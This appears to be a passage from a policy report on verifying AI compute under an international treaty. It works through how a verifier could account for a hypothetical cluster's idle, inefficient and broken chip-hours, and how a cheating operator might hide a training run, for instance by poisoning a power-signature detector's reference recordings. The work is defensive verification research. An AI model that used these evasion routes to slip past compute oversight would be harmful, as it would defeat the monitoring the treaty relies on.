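### How the operator behaved

A company with spare chips usually tries to earn something from them. SpaceX agreed to rent capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to the share-sale filing that Willison (2026) quotes, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. By November 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting out computing capacity, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

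The operator in the worked example gave up a similar opportunity. Mirae Asset estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year in rent, or about $2.60 to $3.10 per chip-hour. At those prices, the operator's 79 million idle chip-hours would have earned $200 million to $250 million. H100s are older than some of the chips at Colossus 1, so they might have rented for less, but a company that declined even half that amount should be able to explain why. It can't easily say it was keeping the chips for its own use, because on terms like SpaceX's it could have had them back within three months.

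An operator may have good reasons for leaving chips idle instead of renting them out. A government laboratory may be unable to let outsiders into its building, and export rules may exclude the likeliest customers. The agreement may also have created the surplus, if the operator bought its chips for training runs that the agreement now forbids. That operator's chips would be idle through no fault of its own, but it would also have the strongest reason to cheat. If the operator did rent the chips out, the verifier would still have to check the tenant's jobs.

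Buying more chips while claiming a surplus is often suspicious, but not always. SpaceX expanded Colossus 2 from 239 MW to 946 MW between January and June 2026, the same months in which it leased out Colossus 1. *Elon Musk mühendislere patladı*, in the Turkish newspaper Takvim, reports that SpaceX has since announced $74 billion of spending on data centers in Arizona and Texas. Those purchases make sense because the new chips are faster and the old ones brought in rent. Neither reason applies to an operator that buys more H100s while 36,800 of its own sit idle and unrented.

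Job queues may be the most revealing business record. If 40% of the working chips were free, a researcher who asked for chips should have received them almost at once. Long waits would contradict the claim, unless the people waiting needed a different type of chip or a very large block in one part of the building. The verifier can also interview researchers, who will probably remember if they spent the quarter repeatedly asking for chips.

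Some companies now keep a separate record of who uses their computing power. Musk began requiring engineers to justify their computing use in weekly reports, according to Takvim, citing the New York Times. An operator with a similar rule would have a quarter's worth of reports, written for another purpose, that a verifier could compare with the scheduler's logs. Like every internal record, the reports would omit any project that management kept secret from ordinary staff.

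### Switched off or waiting

Chips described as "idle" can be in very different states, and the state affects both how quickly a chip could return to work and how easy it is to confirm with a meter that it had no work.

| State | Draw per H100 | Time to return to work |
|---|---|---|
| In a crate, with no building ready | None | Months |
| Installed, server switched off | Almost none | About 20 minutes, or up to 3 hours with tests |
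| On, no program loaded | 72 W | Up to about 10 minutes for a large training job |
| On, program loaded and waiting | 122 W | Almost at once |

The longest time comes from Colossus 2, where xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025 and probably brought its first chips online that October. The 20 minutes for a switched-off server is roughly how long Delta's servers took, on average, to return after an error, and the three hours allow for tests like Reflection AI's. The ten minutes is the restart time that Salpekar and colleagues assumed for Meta's largest jobs.

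A three-hour delay in getting chips running hardly matters to a cheat planning a 60-day training run, but it is a serious problem for an operator that holds chips for sudden demand, because users won't wait even 20 minutes for a reply. The state of the chips can therefore help test the reason given for their being idle. Chips held for busy hours should be on with a program loaded, while chips that have had no customers for three months could just as well be off.

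Leaving the chips on doesn't prove they had work, however, because electricity is cheap compared with the chips. Keeping 36,800 H100s at 122 W for 90 days takes about 9,700 megawatt-hours, which would cost less than $1 million at $80 per megawatt-hour, so an operator might not bother to switch them off. For an honest operator, the main benefit of switching them off is that its meter readings become much harder to dispute.

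The length of each idle spell also matters, because a large training job is slow to regain its normal efficiency after a restart. A hidden job that ran only in one-hour gaps would waste much of each gap, while one with a full day would lose only a few percent. The verifier should ask for a list of idle spells, with the servers and dates of each, and examine the longest first. Thousands of neighbouring chips idle for the same three weeks are a much greater concern than the same number of idle chip-hours scattered across short gaps between experiments.

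### Testing the operator's 79 million chip-hours

"No work" is too vague for any of these tests, so the verifier should ask the operator to divide the 36,800 chips by reason. Suppose it gives this answer:

| Operator's reason | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Still in crates | 10,000 | 21.6 million |
| Installed, but no cooling for them | 8,000 | 17.3 million |
| Held for busy hours | 6,000 | 13.0 million |
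| Waiting between experiments | 8,000 | 17.3 million |
| No customers | 4,800 | 10.4 million |

Inspectors can count the crates and match their serial numbers with the supplier's records. If the verifier sealed the crates on the first day and finds the seals intact on the last, it can accept the 21.6 million chip-hours as idle. If delivery records show that the crates arrived on day 30, the cluster did not have the chips for the first month, and the verifier should subtract 7.2 million chip-hours from the ceiling instead of accepting them as idle.

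To check the claim that 8,000 chips lack cooling, the verifier works out how many chips the site's cooling equipment can support. The 55,200 chips with jobs and the 18,800 that the operator describes as ready to run would need about 103 MW of cooling, and the other 8,000 would add 11 MW. An estimate from photographs is too rough to detect a difference of about a tenth, so inspectors should read the ratings on the equipment and ask when each unit was installed.

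The claim that chips were held for busy hours depends on how much demand varied. The operator's services log how many tokens they produced each hour, and the busiest hour shows how much of the reserve they ever needed. If that was 4,000 chips, the operator has to give another reason for holding the remaining 2,000, such as a margin for a surge that never came. If chips were idle between experiments, the scheduler's log should show many separate gaps between jobs, with short queues throughout. For the 4,800 chips without customers, the operator can show its price list, its correspondence with possible tenants and any offers it refused.

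These checks can raise or lower confidence in the last three explanations, but none of them shows that the chips were idle. Those explanations together cover 18,800 chips and about 41 million chip-hours, enough at 40% MFU for 5.8×10²⁵ operations, almost six times the EU's threshold. Only measurements from the period can greatly reduce the amount in doubt. If panel meters show an average of 122 W per chip, as they might for chips that were waiting with a program loaded, a hidden job could have used at most about 10% of the time. That would leave about 4 million chip-hours in doubt, or 0.6×10²⁵ operations. If nobody installed meters, whether the verifier accepts that the chips were idle for all 41 million chip-hours depends on how far it trusts the operator's paperwork.

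## Adding up the account and sizing the remainder

Each of the operator's three claims leaves some computation in doubt, and the verifier has to add up these amounts to see whether they could hide a violation. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. In each, the verifier estimates a total for the cluster, subtracts what the declared jobs explain, and examines the remainder.

| Method | Total | What the declared jobs explain | Main assumption |
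|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Hours in which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU) | The declared jobs ran efficiently |
| Energy | Operations, estimated from power and other measurements | Declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) | The chips repeated no more work than an agreed limit |
| Signatures | Hours in which chips were active | Hours whose measurements look like a declared job | A hidden job can't imitate a declared one |

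All three fail if the declared jobs are fictional, so the verifier still has to re-run random parts of them.

### Counting chip-hours

Baker and colleagues consider chip-hours fairly easy to count, because cloud companies already bill by them and a meter on each server can show when its chips were active. The number of chip-hours the declared jobs needed is harder to determine. The verifier calculates it using its own estimate of the best realistic MFU. If it used the operator's 24%, the declared jobs would account for all 119 million busy chip-hours, whether or not that figure was accurate.

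Suppose the verifier settles on 45%, which is near the top of the range that people in the industry call normal. An H100 can do 3.56×10¹⁸ operations in an hour at its peak, or 1.6×10¹⁸ at 45%. The declared 1.02×10²⁶ operations then needed 64 million chip-hours. The cluster had 216 million in total, so 152 million are unexplained. (This counts every chip-hour, including those when chips were supposedly broken or idle, because the operator has not yet proved those claims.)

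The same result in operations starts from the achievable throughput, which is what the cluster could have done if all its chips had run at 45% for 90 days:

7.69×10²⁶ × 0.45 = 3.46×10²⁶ operations

Subtracting the declared 1.02×10²⁶ leaves a remainder of about 2.4×10²⁶. It divides among the three claims as follows:

| Claim | Chip-hours in doubt | Operations possible at 45% | Compared with 10²⁵ |
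|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs ran inefficiently | 56 million | 0.9×10²⁶ | 9 times |
| Chips had no work | 79 million | 1.3×10²⁶ | 13 times |
| Chips were out of service | 17 million | 0.3×10²⁶ | 3 times |

The last column uses the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations. These figures are upper limits on hidden work, not estimates of it. But a job of that size would need 6.2 million chip-hours at 45% MFU, or 2.9% of the cluster's time, so each claim covers enough capacity to hide one.

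The result depends on the 45% figure, which is a judgement, so the next table repeats the calculation with 35% and 55%. Its results are in units of 10²⁶ operations.

| Best realistic MFU | Achievable throughput | Remainder | Inefficiency | No work | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 45% | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 55% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

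Each percentage point of MFU changes the remainder by about 0.08×10²⁶ operations, so a disagreement of a point and a half changes it by more than the EU's threshold. The part attributed to inefficiency is the most sensitive and almost triples between the top and bottom rows. But no reasonable choice of MFU makes the whole remainder small. Even if the verifier accepted the operator's 24% as the best anyone could do, the idle and broken chips could still have done 0.8×10²⁶ operations, eight times the threshold. The verifier therefore can't settle the account without evidence about the chips that supposedly did nothing.

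The peak rate is another weak point in the method. A manufacturer in the operator's own country could understate how fast its chips are, which would make the declared jobs appear to need more hours. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips or, for more precision, stripping a chip down layer by layer and scanning its circuits. The risk matters little for H100s, which people worldwide have tested, but it could matter for a chip that only one country uses.

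### Estimating operations from energy

Instead of assuming an MFU, the verifier can try to measure how many operations the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose recording each chip's power draw and multiplying it by the chip's energy efficiency:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(M(t)) dt

Here P(t) is the power at time t and E is the number of operations the chip does per joule. M(t) stands for whatever helps the verifier work out E at that moment, such as the chip's temperature, its cooling, its wear and measurements of similar chips.

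The total includes repeated operations, so the verifier multiplies the declared operations by an allowed ratio of HFU to MFU. A ratio of 1 allows no repetition, and 1.33 allows one full recomputation in every training step.

In the worked example, suppose the busy chips averaged 580 W on the meters. Over 119 million chip-hours they used 69 gigawatt-hours, or 2.5×10¹⁴ joules. To avoid missing hidden work, the verifier assumes a high efficiency. It might use the speed of the fastest H100 training run in the earlier comparison, 558 trillion operations per second per chip, and assume that each chip drew its full 700 W. This gives 0.8 trillion operations per joule, so the busy chips could have done 2.0×10²⁶ operations.

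The declared jobs explain only 1.0×10²⁶ of these operations. Allowing for full recomputation raises that to about 1.4×10²⁶, which still leaves 0.6×10²⁶ unexplained. If the operator is honest, its chips did only about 0.4 trillion operations per joule, and the unexplained operations never happened. The estimate now depends on an assumed energy efficiency instead of an assumed MFU, which causes much the same problem.

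The physics explains why one power reading fits many answers. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a system for predicting the power use of AI programs, uses the standard equation for the power a chip spends on activity:

dynamic power = utilization × C × V² × f

A chip's dynamic power is aCV²f, where a is how busy the chip is, C is a constant for the hardware, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If an operator lowers voltage and frequency by 10% each, V²f falls by 27%. The chip could then be 37% busier on the same dynamic power and do about 23% more work.

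EnergAIzer predicted the power of three common types of calculation on an A100 with an average error of 3.1 to 3.8%. A verifier has to estimate operations from power instead, which makes the relative error larger. On the A100 line in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, an error of 3.5% at 300 W corresponds to more than two points of MFU, or about a tenth of the operations of a job running at 24% MFU. In the example, a tenth of the declared work is 10²⁵ operations, which equals the EU's threshold.

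*Wattchmen* (2026) describes a finer approach. It measures the energy that small test programs use over long runs, then solves a system of equations to find the energy each type of instruction uses. It can then predict a program's energy use from a record of the instructions the program ran. A verifier could use a table of these per-instruction values to check whether a declared job should have used the metered energy. The verifier can't easily use the table to identify an unknown job, because many mixtures of instructions add up to the same energy.

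Baker and colleagues accept that a power reading may only narrow a chip's work to a few possibilities, such as one number of operations if it was training and another if it was serving users. The operator would then show results that match one of them. They point out that an operator could exploit this by lying about which server did which job. Suppose one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that each server did the job it is worse at, for a total of 100 units of each job. If each actually did the job it is better at, the operator has another 100 units of each to hide. They propose requiring operators to assign jobs to servers efficiently, which an honest operator would want to do anyway.

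The energy method suits inference better than training. Chips serving a finished model normally repeat no operations, so HFU equals MFU and the verifier can drop the ratio between them. Energy efficiency is still uncertain, because a service that must answer quickly may run its chips in a way that wastes energy.

A verifier can't apply the strictest versions of the chip-hour and energy methods to the same training job, because an honest operator could meet either standard but might be unable to meet both. The strictest chip-hour method assumes a very high MFU, which often requires recomputing some results to save memory, while the strictest energy method assumes no recomputation.

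### Matching physical signatures

In the signature method, the verifier counts the chip-hours whose physical signature fits a declared job and treats the rest as unexplained, without converting anything into operations. The operator does not have to justify a job's inefficiency, provided the job always runs in the same inefficient way.

Scher and Thiergart doubted that measurements such as power would be enough to classify work when a state was trying to disguise it. They thought classification would be more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could record correctly labelled examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this idea on one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. He clamped a probe to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running inference or training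 a model. He then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that it flagged anything that looked different from that work.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

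These are strong results for a small experiment. The chip trained a model with only 168 million parameters, and the permitted work included no training. In the worked example the operator declares training jobs, so the verifier would have to tell hidden training from declared training. Kimpson did not test that case, or an operator that adjusts its disguise to fool this particular detector.

False alarms would also be a problem at scale. One alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip would mean about 11,000 alarms an hour on 100,000 chips. A single alarm is too little data for a reliable rate, but a rate a thousand times lower would still produce more than 24,000 alarms over the 90 days. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns that a large training job would have to cause, such as alarms that continue for hours on thousands of connected chips.

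The method also depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly on idle chips, a fault that any verifier would notice. But if an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it with no sign of a fault. The verifier therefore has to control what runs on the chips during the recording, which takes more access than clamping a probe to a cable.

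### Too strict or too generous

Suppose the operator is honest and its jobs really ran at 24%. A verifier who assumes the jobs could have reached 55% will calculate that they needed only 52 million chip-hours. The other 67 million will look like a hidden job of up to 1.3×10²⁶ operations, and the operator can't produce records of it because it never existed.

Now suppose the operator is cheating and its declared jobs ran at 45%, so they needed 64 million chip-hours. A verifier who assumes 35% was the best possible will credit them with 82 million. The extra 18 million chip-hours are enough for a hidden job of 2.9×10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the EU's threshold, and this job won't appear in the remainder.

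Raising or lowering the assumed MFU reduces one error but increases the other, so the verifier needs a better estimate to reduce both. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming an MFU that operators can achieve in practice rather than a large overestimate, and they list modelling the best MFU for a given job and cluster as an unsolved research problem.

A simple improvement is to set a separate realistic best MFU for each type of work. Suppose, as before, that half of the 119 million busy chip-hours went to pretraining at 36% and half to reinforcement learning and inference at 12%, and that the verifier sets the best realistic figures at 45% and 20%. The pretraining jobs could then have finished in 12 million fewer chip-hours and the others in 24 million fewer, which puts 36 million chip-hours in doubt instead of 56 million. That is still enough for a pretraining run of 5.7×10²⁵ operations,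 because a hidden job need not be of the same type as the declared ones. The verifier should therefore do the subtraction in chip-hours and convert to operations only at the end, using the MFU of the hidden job it is concerned about.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests a more detailed version of the same idea, called resource accounting. If the verifier re-runs a job exactly, it learns the batch size, the software and how the operator divided the work among chips. It can then simulate how busy the hardware should have been and compare the result with the number of tokens the job processed. This would replace a general figure such as 45% with a prediction for that job. Cankaya says others are working on the method but have not yet published it.

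Another proposal, from Baker and colleagues, is to give the honest operator technical assistance so that it can reach the MFU the verifier assumes. The operator might even pay for this help, since using chips more efficiently saves money. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to giving technology to a rival, but think the rival's gains would be limited because training at about 50% of peak is already common.

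Most of the recent published averages reviewed earlier were below 30%, which suggests that 45% is too optimistic. Raising this operator's utilization from 24% to 45% would also almost double the output of its busy chips, which would be odd under an agreement meant to slow AI development.

For the energy method, the equivalent reply is the operator's promise to keep its ratio of HFU to MFU below an agreed limit, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how much work the chips repeated. Baker and colleagues warn that banning repetition altogether would make training much less efficient.

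The verifier also needs to know how often its methods go wrong before it relies on them. Cankaya argues that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating. But if operators can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, they have less reason to fear being caught. He recommends testing the whole system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. For compute accounting, the verifier could test its methods on a cluster whose owner has agreed to let it see everything. If the account leaves a remainder of 20% there, the same remainder elsewhere is weak evidence of cheating.

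### The remainder after the evidence

The 2.4×10²⁶ operations in the example are a starting point, because the verifier has not yet accepted any of the operator's explanations. How far the number falls depends on what evidence exists. This table brings together the results of the earlier checks, in millions of chip-hours:

| Claim | Before any evidence | Records and inspections only | With instruments in place from the start |
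|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs ran inefficiently | 55.6 | 55.6 | 1.2 |
| Chips had no work | 79.5 | 40.6 | 4.1 |
| Chips were out of service | 17.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 152.4 | 99.5 | 8.6 |
| Operations possible at 45% MFU | 24.4×10²⁵ | 15.9×10²⁵ | 1.4×10²⁵ |

In the middle column, the verifier accepts the claims about sealed crates and missing cooling, and downtime up to the high estimate from published repair rates. It does not accept any claimed inefficiency beyond 45%, because nobody filed fingerprints of the code when the jobs began.

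In the last column, the operator filed those fingerprints and the verifier had its meters installed on the first day. The meters limit hidden work on the idle chips to about a tenth of the time. For the declared jobs, the verifier re-runs 300 randomly chosen segments, and all of them match.

Cankaya gives the formula for what such a sample proves. If a share p of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

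1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of the segments. If every check passes, the verifier can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the segments, or about 1.2 million chip-hours, are false. The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the cluster. But the formula assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it, so it doesn't account for tricks that fool the re-run.

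The last two columns show how much the account depends on preparation. Records alone leave enough chip-hours unaccounted for to allow a training run 16 times the EU's threshold. Good instruments reduce the unaccounted share to 4% of the cluster's chip-hours, which is still enough for a run of 1.4×10²⁵ operations.

The verifier may also need to keep a safety margin below the threshold, because an operator could combine a small violation on declared chips with another on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limits for declared and hidden chips at half the overall limit each. In this example, the verifier would look for 0.5×10²⁵ operations, which is less than 1.5% of the cluster's achievable throughput.

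### What nuclear inspectors do with missing material

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades at plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, where the amount held never quite matches the books. The European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines the term in its title as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the accounts. Some plutonium may stick inside pipes, and no instrument measures plutonium exactly.

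A plant's output may seem smaller than its input in one year and larger in another, according to *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. Inspectors therefore compare the gap between the two with the measurement error. A gap of 2 kg means little if the instruments could be wrong by 3 kg, but it is alarming if they are accurate to 0.1 kg.

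The statistics behind this judgement also apply to chips. Suppose a verifier's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the verifier raises the alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.64σ, it will accuse an honest operator one time in 20. It will catch a cheat 19 times in 20 if the hidden amount is 1.64σ above that threshold, so the smallest violation it can reliably detect is about 3.3σ.

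In the worked example, one point of MFU on the busy chips equals 0.42×10²⁵ operations. If the verifier's estimate of the MFU that the declared jobs should have reached has a standard deviation of 5 points, the verifier can reliably catch only violations above about 7×10²⁵ operations. To catch a violation of 10²⁵, it would need an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. MFU across the 608 Nvidia jobs described earlier had a standard deviation of 10.9 points, so a general average would be far too imprecise an estimate.

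Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that compute verifiers lack. First, plutonium doesn't disappear when nobody uses it, so the gap at an honestly run plant should be close to zero on average. The remainder at an honestly run cluster is almost always well above zero, because unused computing time is lost. Second, nuclear inspectors can go back and measure again, while compute verifiers can't re-measure chip-hours that have already passed. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by taking a new inventory of the plant, although this is slow and expensive.

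### Why a tolerable percentage depends on size

The IAEA judges missing material against a fixed amount, called a significant quantity, and not only as a percentage. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines this as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kg. The same paper cites an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figure should be about eight times lower.

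Because a significant quantity is a fixed amount, a larger plant needs more accurate measurements. Testimony in the Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan* put the error in measuring plutonium during processing at 1% in either direction, even in theory. CNIC reports that Japan's Tokai plant separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, so a 1% error there would be 2.6 kg, or about a third of a significant quantity. The newer Rokkasho plant was expected to separate about 3.5 tons during its tests, so a 1% error would be about 35 kg, or more than four significant quantities.

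This problem has troubled inspectors at several large plants. The US laboratory PNNL writes that the Barnwell plant, which the United States had built by the late 1970s to process five tons of heavy metal a day, challenged the IAEA's ability to meet its detection goals. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of MIT concluded in 1990 that the agency could not meet those goals at large plutonium plants, for both technical and political reasons.

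AI clusters have the same problem. If the amount that matters is 10²⁵ operations, its share of what a cluster can do falls as the cluster grows. The table assumes H100s running at 45% MFU for 90 days:

| Cluster | Achievable throughput | What a 5% error could hide | 10²⁵ operations as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips | 1.7×10²⁵ | 0.09×10²⁵ | 58% |
| 100,000 chips | 35×10²⁵ | 1.7×10²⁵ | 2.9% |
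| 1 million chips | 346×10²⁵ | 17×10²⁵ | 0.3% |

A verifier could leave a quarter of the computing on a 5,000-chip cluster unexplained and still be sure that no run of 10²⁵ operations took place there in that period. At 100,000 chips, it would have to explain more than 97%. At a million, it would have to explain 99.7%, and no accounting method described here comes close to that. An agreement that allowed every operator the same unexplained percentage would be needlessly strict with small clusters and would let operators of the largest ones hide a very large run.

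Small remainders can also add up over time. CNIC points out that a plant could lose less than a significant quantity each year and still lose more than one over several years. A training run can likewise continue across reporting periods, because the operator can save the model and resume later. If a remainder of 0.5×10²⁵ operations passed inspection every quarter, an operator could finish a run of 2×10²⁵ within a year. The verifier should therefore keep a running total for each cluster instead of starting from zero in every period.

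Japan's government answered such criticism by saying that its inspectors rely on surveillance and seals as well as material accounts. The verifier of a very large cluster would also have to use surveillance and seals, because it is much easier to show that 10,000 crated chips never left their crates than to estimate the efficiency of a million busy chips to within a fraction of a percentage point.

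## Whether to count installed capacity or achieved throughput

Suppose the verifier confirms, using seals, meters and re-runs, that 36,800 of the operator's chips were idle and that the declared jobs ran at an MFU of 24%. The cluster then did 1.02×10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 6.7×10²⁶ fewer than its theoretical maximum. The verifier may still have reason to worry, because the operator could start using the idle chips at any time.

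An agreement therefore has to specify which quantity it limits. Installed capacity is the number of chips times their peak rate, whether or not the chips are running. Achieved throughput is the computation the cluster performed, and achievable throughput is what it could have performed at the best realistic MFU. The right choice depends on which danger the negotiators want to prevent.

### What the limit is for

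One possible danger is a particular training run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and puts those above 10²² under supervision. Under such a rule, proven idle time need not count towards the limits, because an idle chip contributes nothing to a training run and its unused hours can't be saved for later.

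Negotiators might instead want to slow AI research as a whole. Researchers make progress through thousands of small experiments as well as a few large runs, so the limit should apply to all the computation they use in a quarter, which excludes idle chips. But a fixed quarterly allowance would allow more progress each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, which is why their draft restricts research as well as computation.

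The third danger is breakout, in which a state abandons the agreement and races to finish before anyone can stop it. Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. Nobody can calculate that, but the time needed for a forbidden training run of a given size is easy to work out. The table assumes that the operator's H100s run at 45% MFU:

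| Chips used | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 26 days |
| The 74,000 that could start within a day | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 35 days |
| The 18,800 that were idle but ready to run | 33 hours | 14 days | 138 days |

The second row leaves out the chips that were broken, in crates or without cooling. Failures would slow a single job on so many chips, but even at the operator's own figure of 24%, the whole cluster would need only five days for 10²⁵ operations. A forecast from last quarter's achieved throughput would give nearly nine days, because it assumes the idle chips stay idle.

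The operator's honesty about past use hardly matters for breakout. If reports are due every 90 days, the operator could submit a truthful one, start a run of 10²⁵ operations the next morning and finish 12 weeks before the next report is due. Idle chips may even make breakout easier, since the operator doesn't have to take them away from paying customers.

### The case for installed capacity

A verifier can count chips without knowing what they are used for. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how much computing power a state owns requires only declarations and a search for undeclared clusters. In the worked example, such a cap would remove the disputes over inefficient jobs, idle chips and repairs, and the operator could keep its code and models private. Scher and colleagues apply the same logic to broken and surplus chips, which their draft treats as working until inspectors certify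 their destruction.

The weak point of a cap on installed capacity is undeclared chips. Every declared chip uses up part of the allowance even when it is switched off, so operators have a stronger reason to hide chips than they would under a limit on work done. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite Epoch AI data that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further tracing would probably leave about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that a state might be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

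Supporters also argue that counting chips gives operators no reason to understate their efficiency. If the verifier multiplied the operator's 119 million busy chip-hours by the operator's own MFU, an operator that reported 24% instead of a true 40% would take 0.68×10²⁶ operations off its total. Under a cap on installed capacity, it would gain nothing from the false report. It would, however, have a strong reason to look for real improvements, because better software gets more work out of the same number of chips.

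The speed of such improvements is a reason to count installed capacity, because a low MFU today is little assurance of a low MFU next quarter. But future improvements do not change how much computation the cluster has already done, and the possible gain is limited. A cluster at 24% MFU could improve by a factor of 2.3 if it matched the best training runs reviewed earlier, which is less than the factor of four that its peak rate suggests.

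The remaining argument is that idle chips can start at any time. This is true of the 18,800 chips the operator described as ready, but much less true of the 10,000 in crates and the 8,000 without cooling. If inspectors have sealed the crates, a broken seal would give them some warning. A simple count treats all these chips alike, so it gives the operator no reason to accept seals.

### The case for achieved throughput

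Only computation that takes place can break a limit on training, so an operator that owns 100,000 chips and trains nothing has not broken one. A rule that treated it as a violator would punish it for what it might do. This principle is hard to fault, but the verifier can apply it only by knowing what the chips did. Without meters and filed fingerprints, the verifier in the worked example could not rule out a hidden run many times the size of the EU's threshold. Achieved throughput is therefore the fairer measure only where instruments can measure it.

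The EU's rule is based on work done. The European Commission (2025) accepts two kinds of estimate, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak rate and their average utilization. For the operator's jobs, this gives the same 1.02×10²⁶ operations as before. The developer supplies the utilization figure, and a low one helps it stay under the threshold of 10²⁵. But a regulator that asks for both estimates can divide the architecture-based total by the chips' peak output over the same hours. This gives the MFU that the developer must have reached, and the regulator can ask whether it is plausible.

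The EU's rules suit companies that expect to keep dealing with a regulator. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must record how they made their estimates and notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold. The cluster in the worked example could do that much computation in 2.6 days, so the notice could arrive after training had finished. Notice that late is acceptable for a rule that regulates finished models, but it would be useless against breakout.

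Regulators also have to decide which work counts. PPC Land reports that the Commission's total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Generating data is inference, so whether an inference run counts toward a training total depends on what the operator does with the output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods. A verifier who counted installed capacity would avoid these questions.

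Another objection to installed capacity is that it penalizes overbuilding and poor software. By one account, xAI's Colossus 1 used less than half of its capacity in 2025, but all of it would have counted against xAI's allowance. If two operators each own 100,000 H100s, and better software lets one run them at 44% MFU while the other reaches 11%, the first gets four times as much work from the same allowance. A state with less experienced engineers might refuse to sign on those terms.

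The weight of this objection depends on the agreement's purpose. Counting unused chips against an operator is unfair if the aim is to limit training runs, but those chips are the problem if the aim is to prevent breakout. Poor software is also a weak excuse in the second case, because the operator might fix it within months or get better software from someone else.

Peak figures also overstate what any cluster can do, as critics of installed capacity say, but negotiators can allow for this when they set the limit. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. They chose that number by assuming that the chips would train in FP8 at 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit therefore depends on an assumed efficiency,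 which negotiators would debate once instead of at every inspection.

Other proposals also pair a limit on training with a limit on speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list two, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, that ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Miotti and colleagues also limit computing speed to 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Aguirre limits it to 10²⁰. Dividing the limit on training by the limit on speed shows how long a cluster of the largest permitted size would need to break the training limit:

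| Proposal | Limit on a training run | Limit on speed or size | Time to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 16 H100-equivalents, unmonitored | 2 years at 50% in FP8 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | 10¹⁹ operations a second | 7 years at 45% |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁰ operations a second | 8 months at 45% |

Baker and colleagues note that a smaller cluster can usually do the same work as a slightly larger one given slightly more time. A limit on speed can therefore only delay a forbidden run. How much delay is enough depends on how quickly other states could detect a breakout and respond.

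### How earlier treaties counted

Arms-control treaties have limited both capacity and use. Scher and colleagues mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships whether or not they left port, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines capacity more precisely. A plant's production capacity is the amount of a chemical it could make in a year with the process it uses, or plans to use if the process isn't yet running. This figure is the plant's nameplate capacity, which is the output demonstrated in one or more test runs under conditions optimized for maximum quantity. If no nameplate figure exists, a theoretical calculation replaces it.

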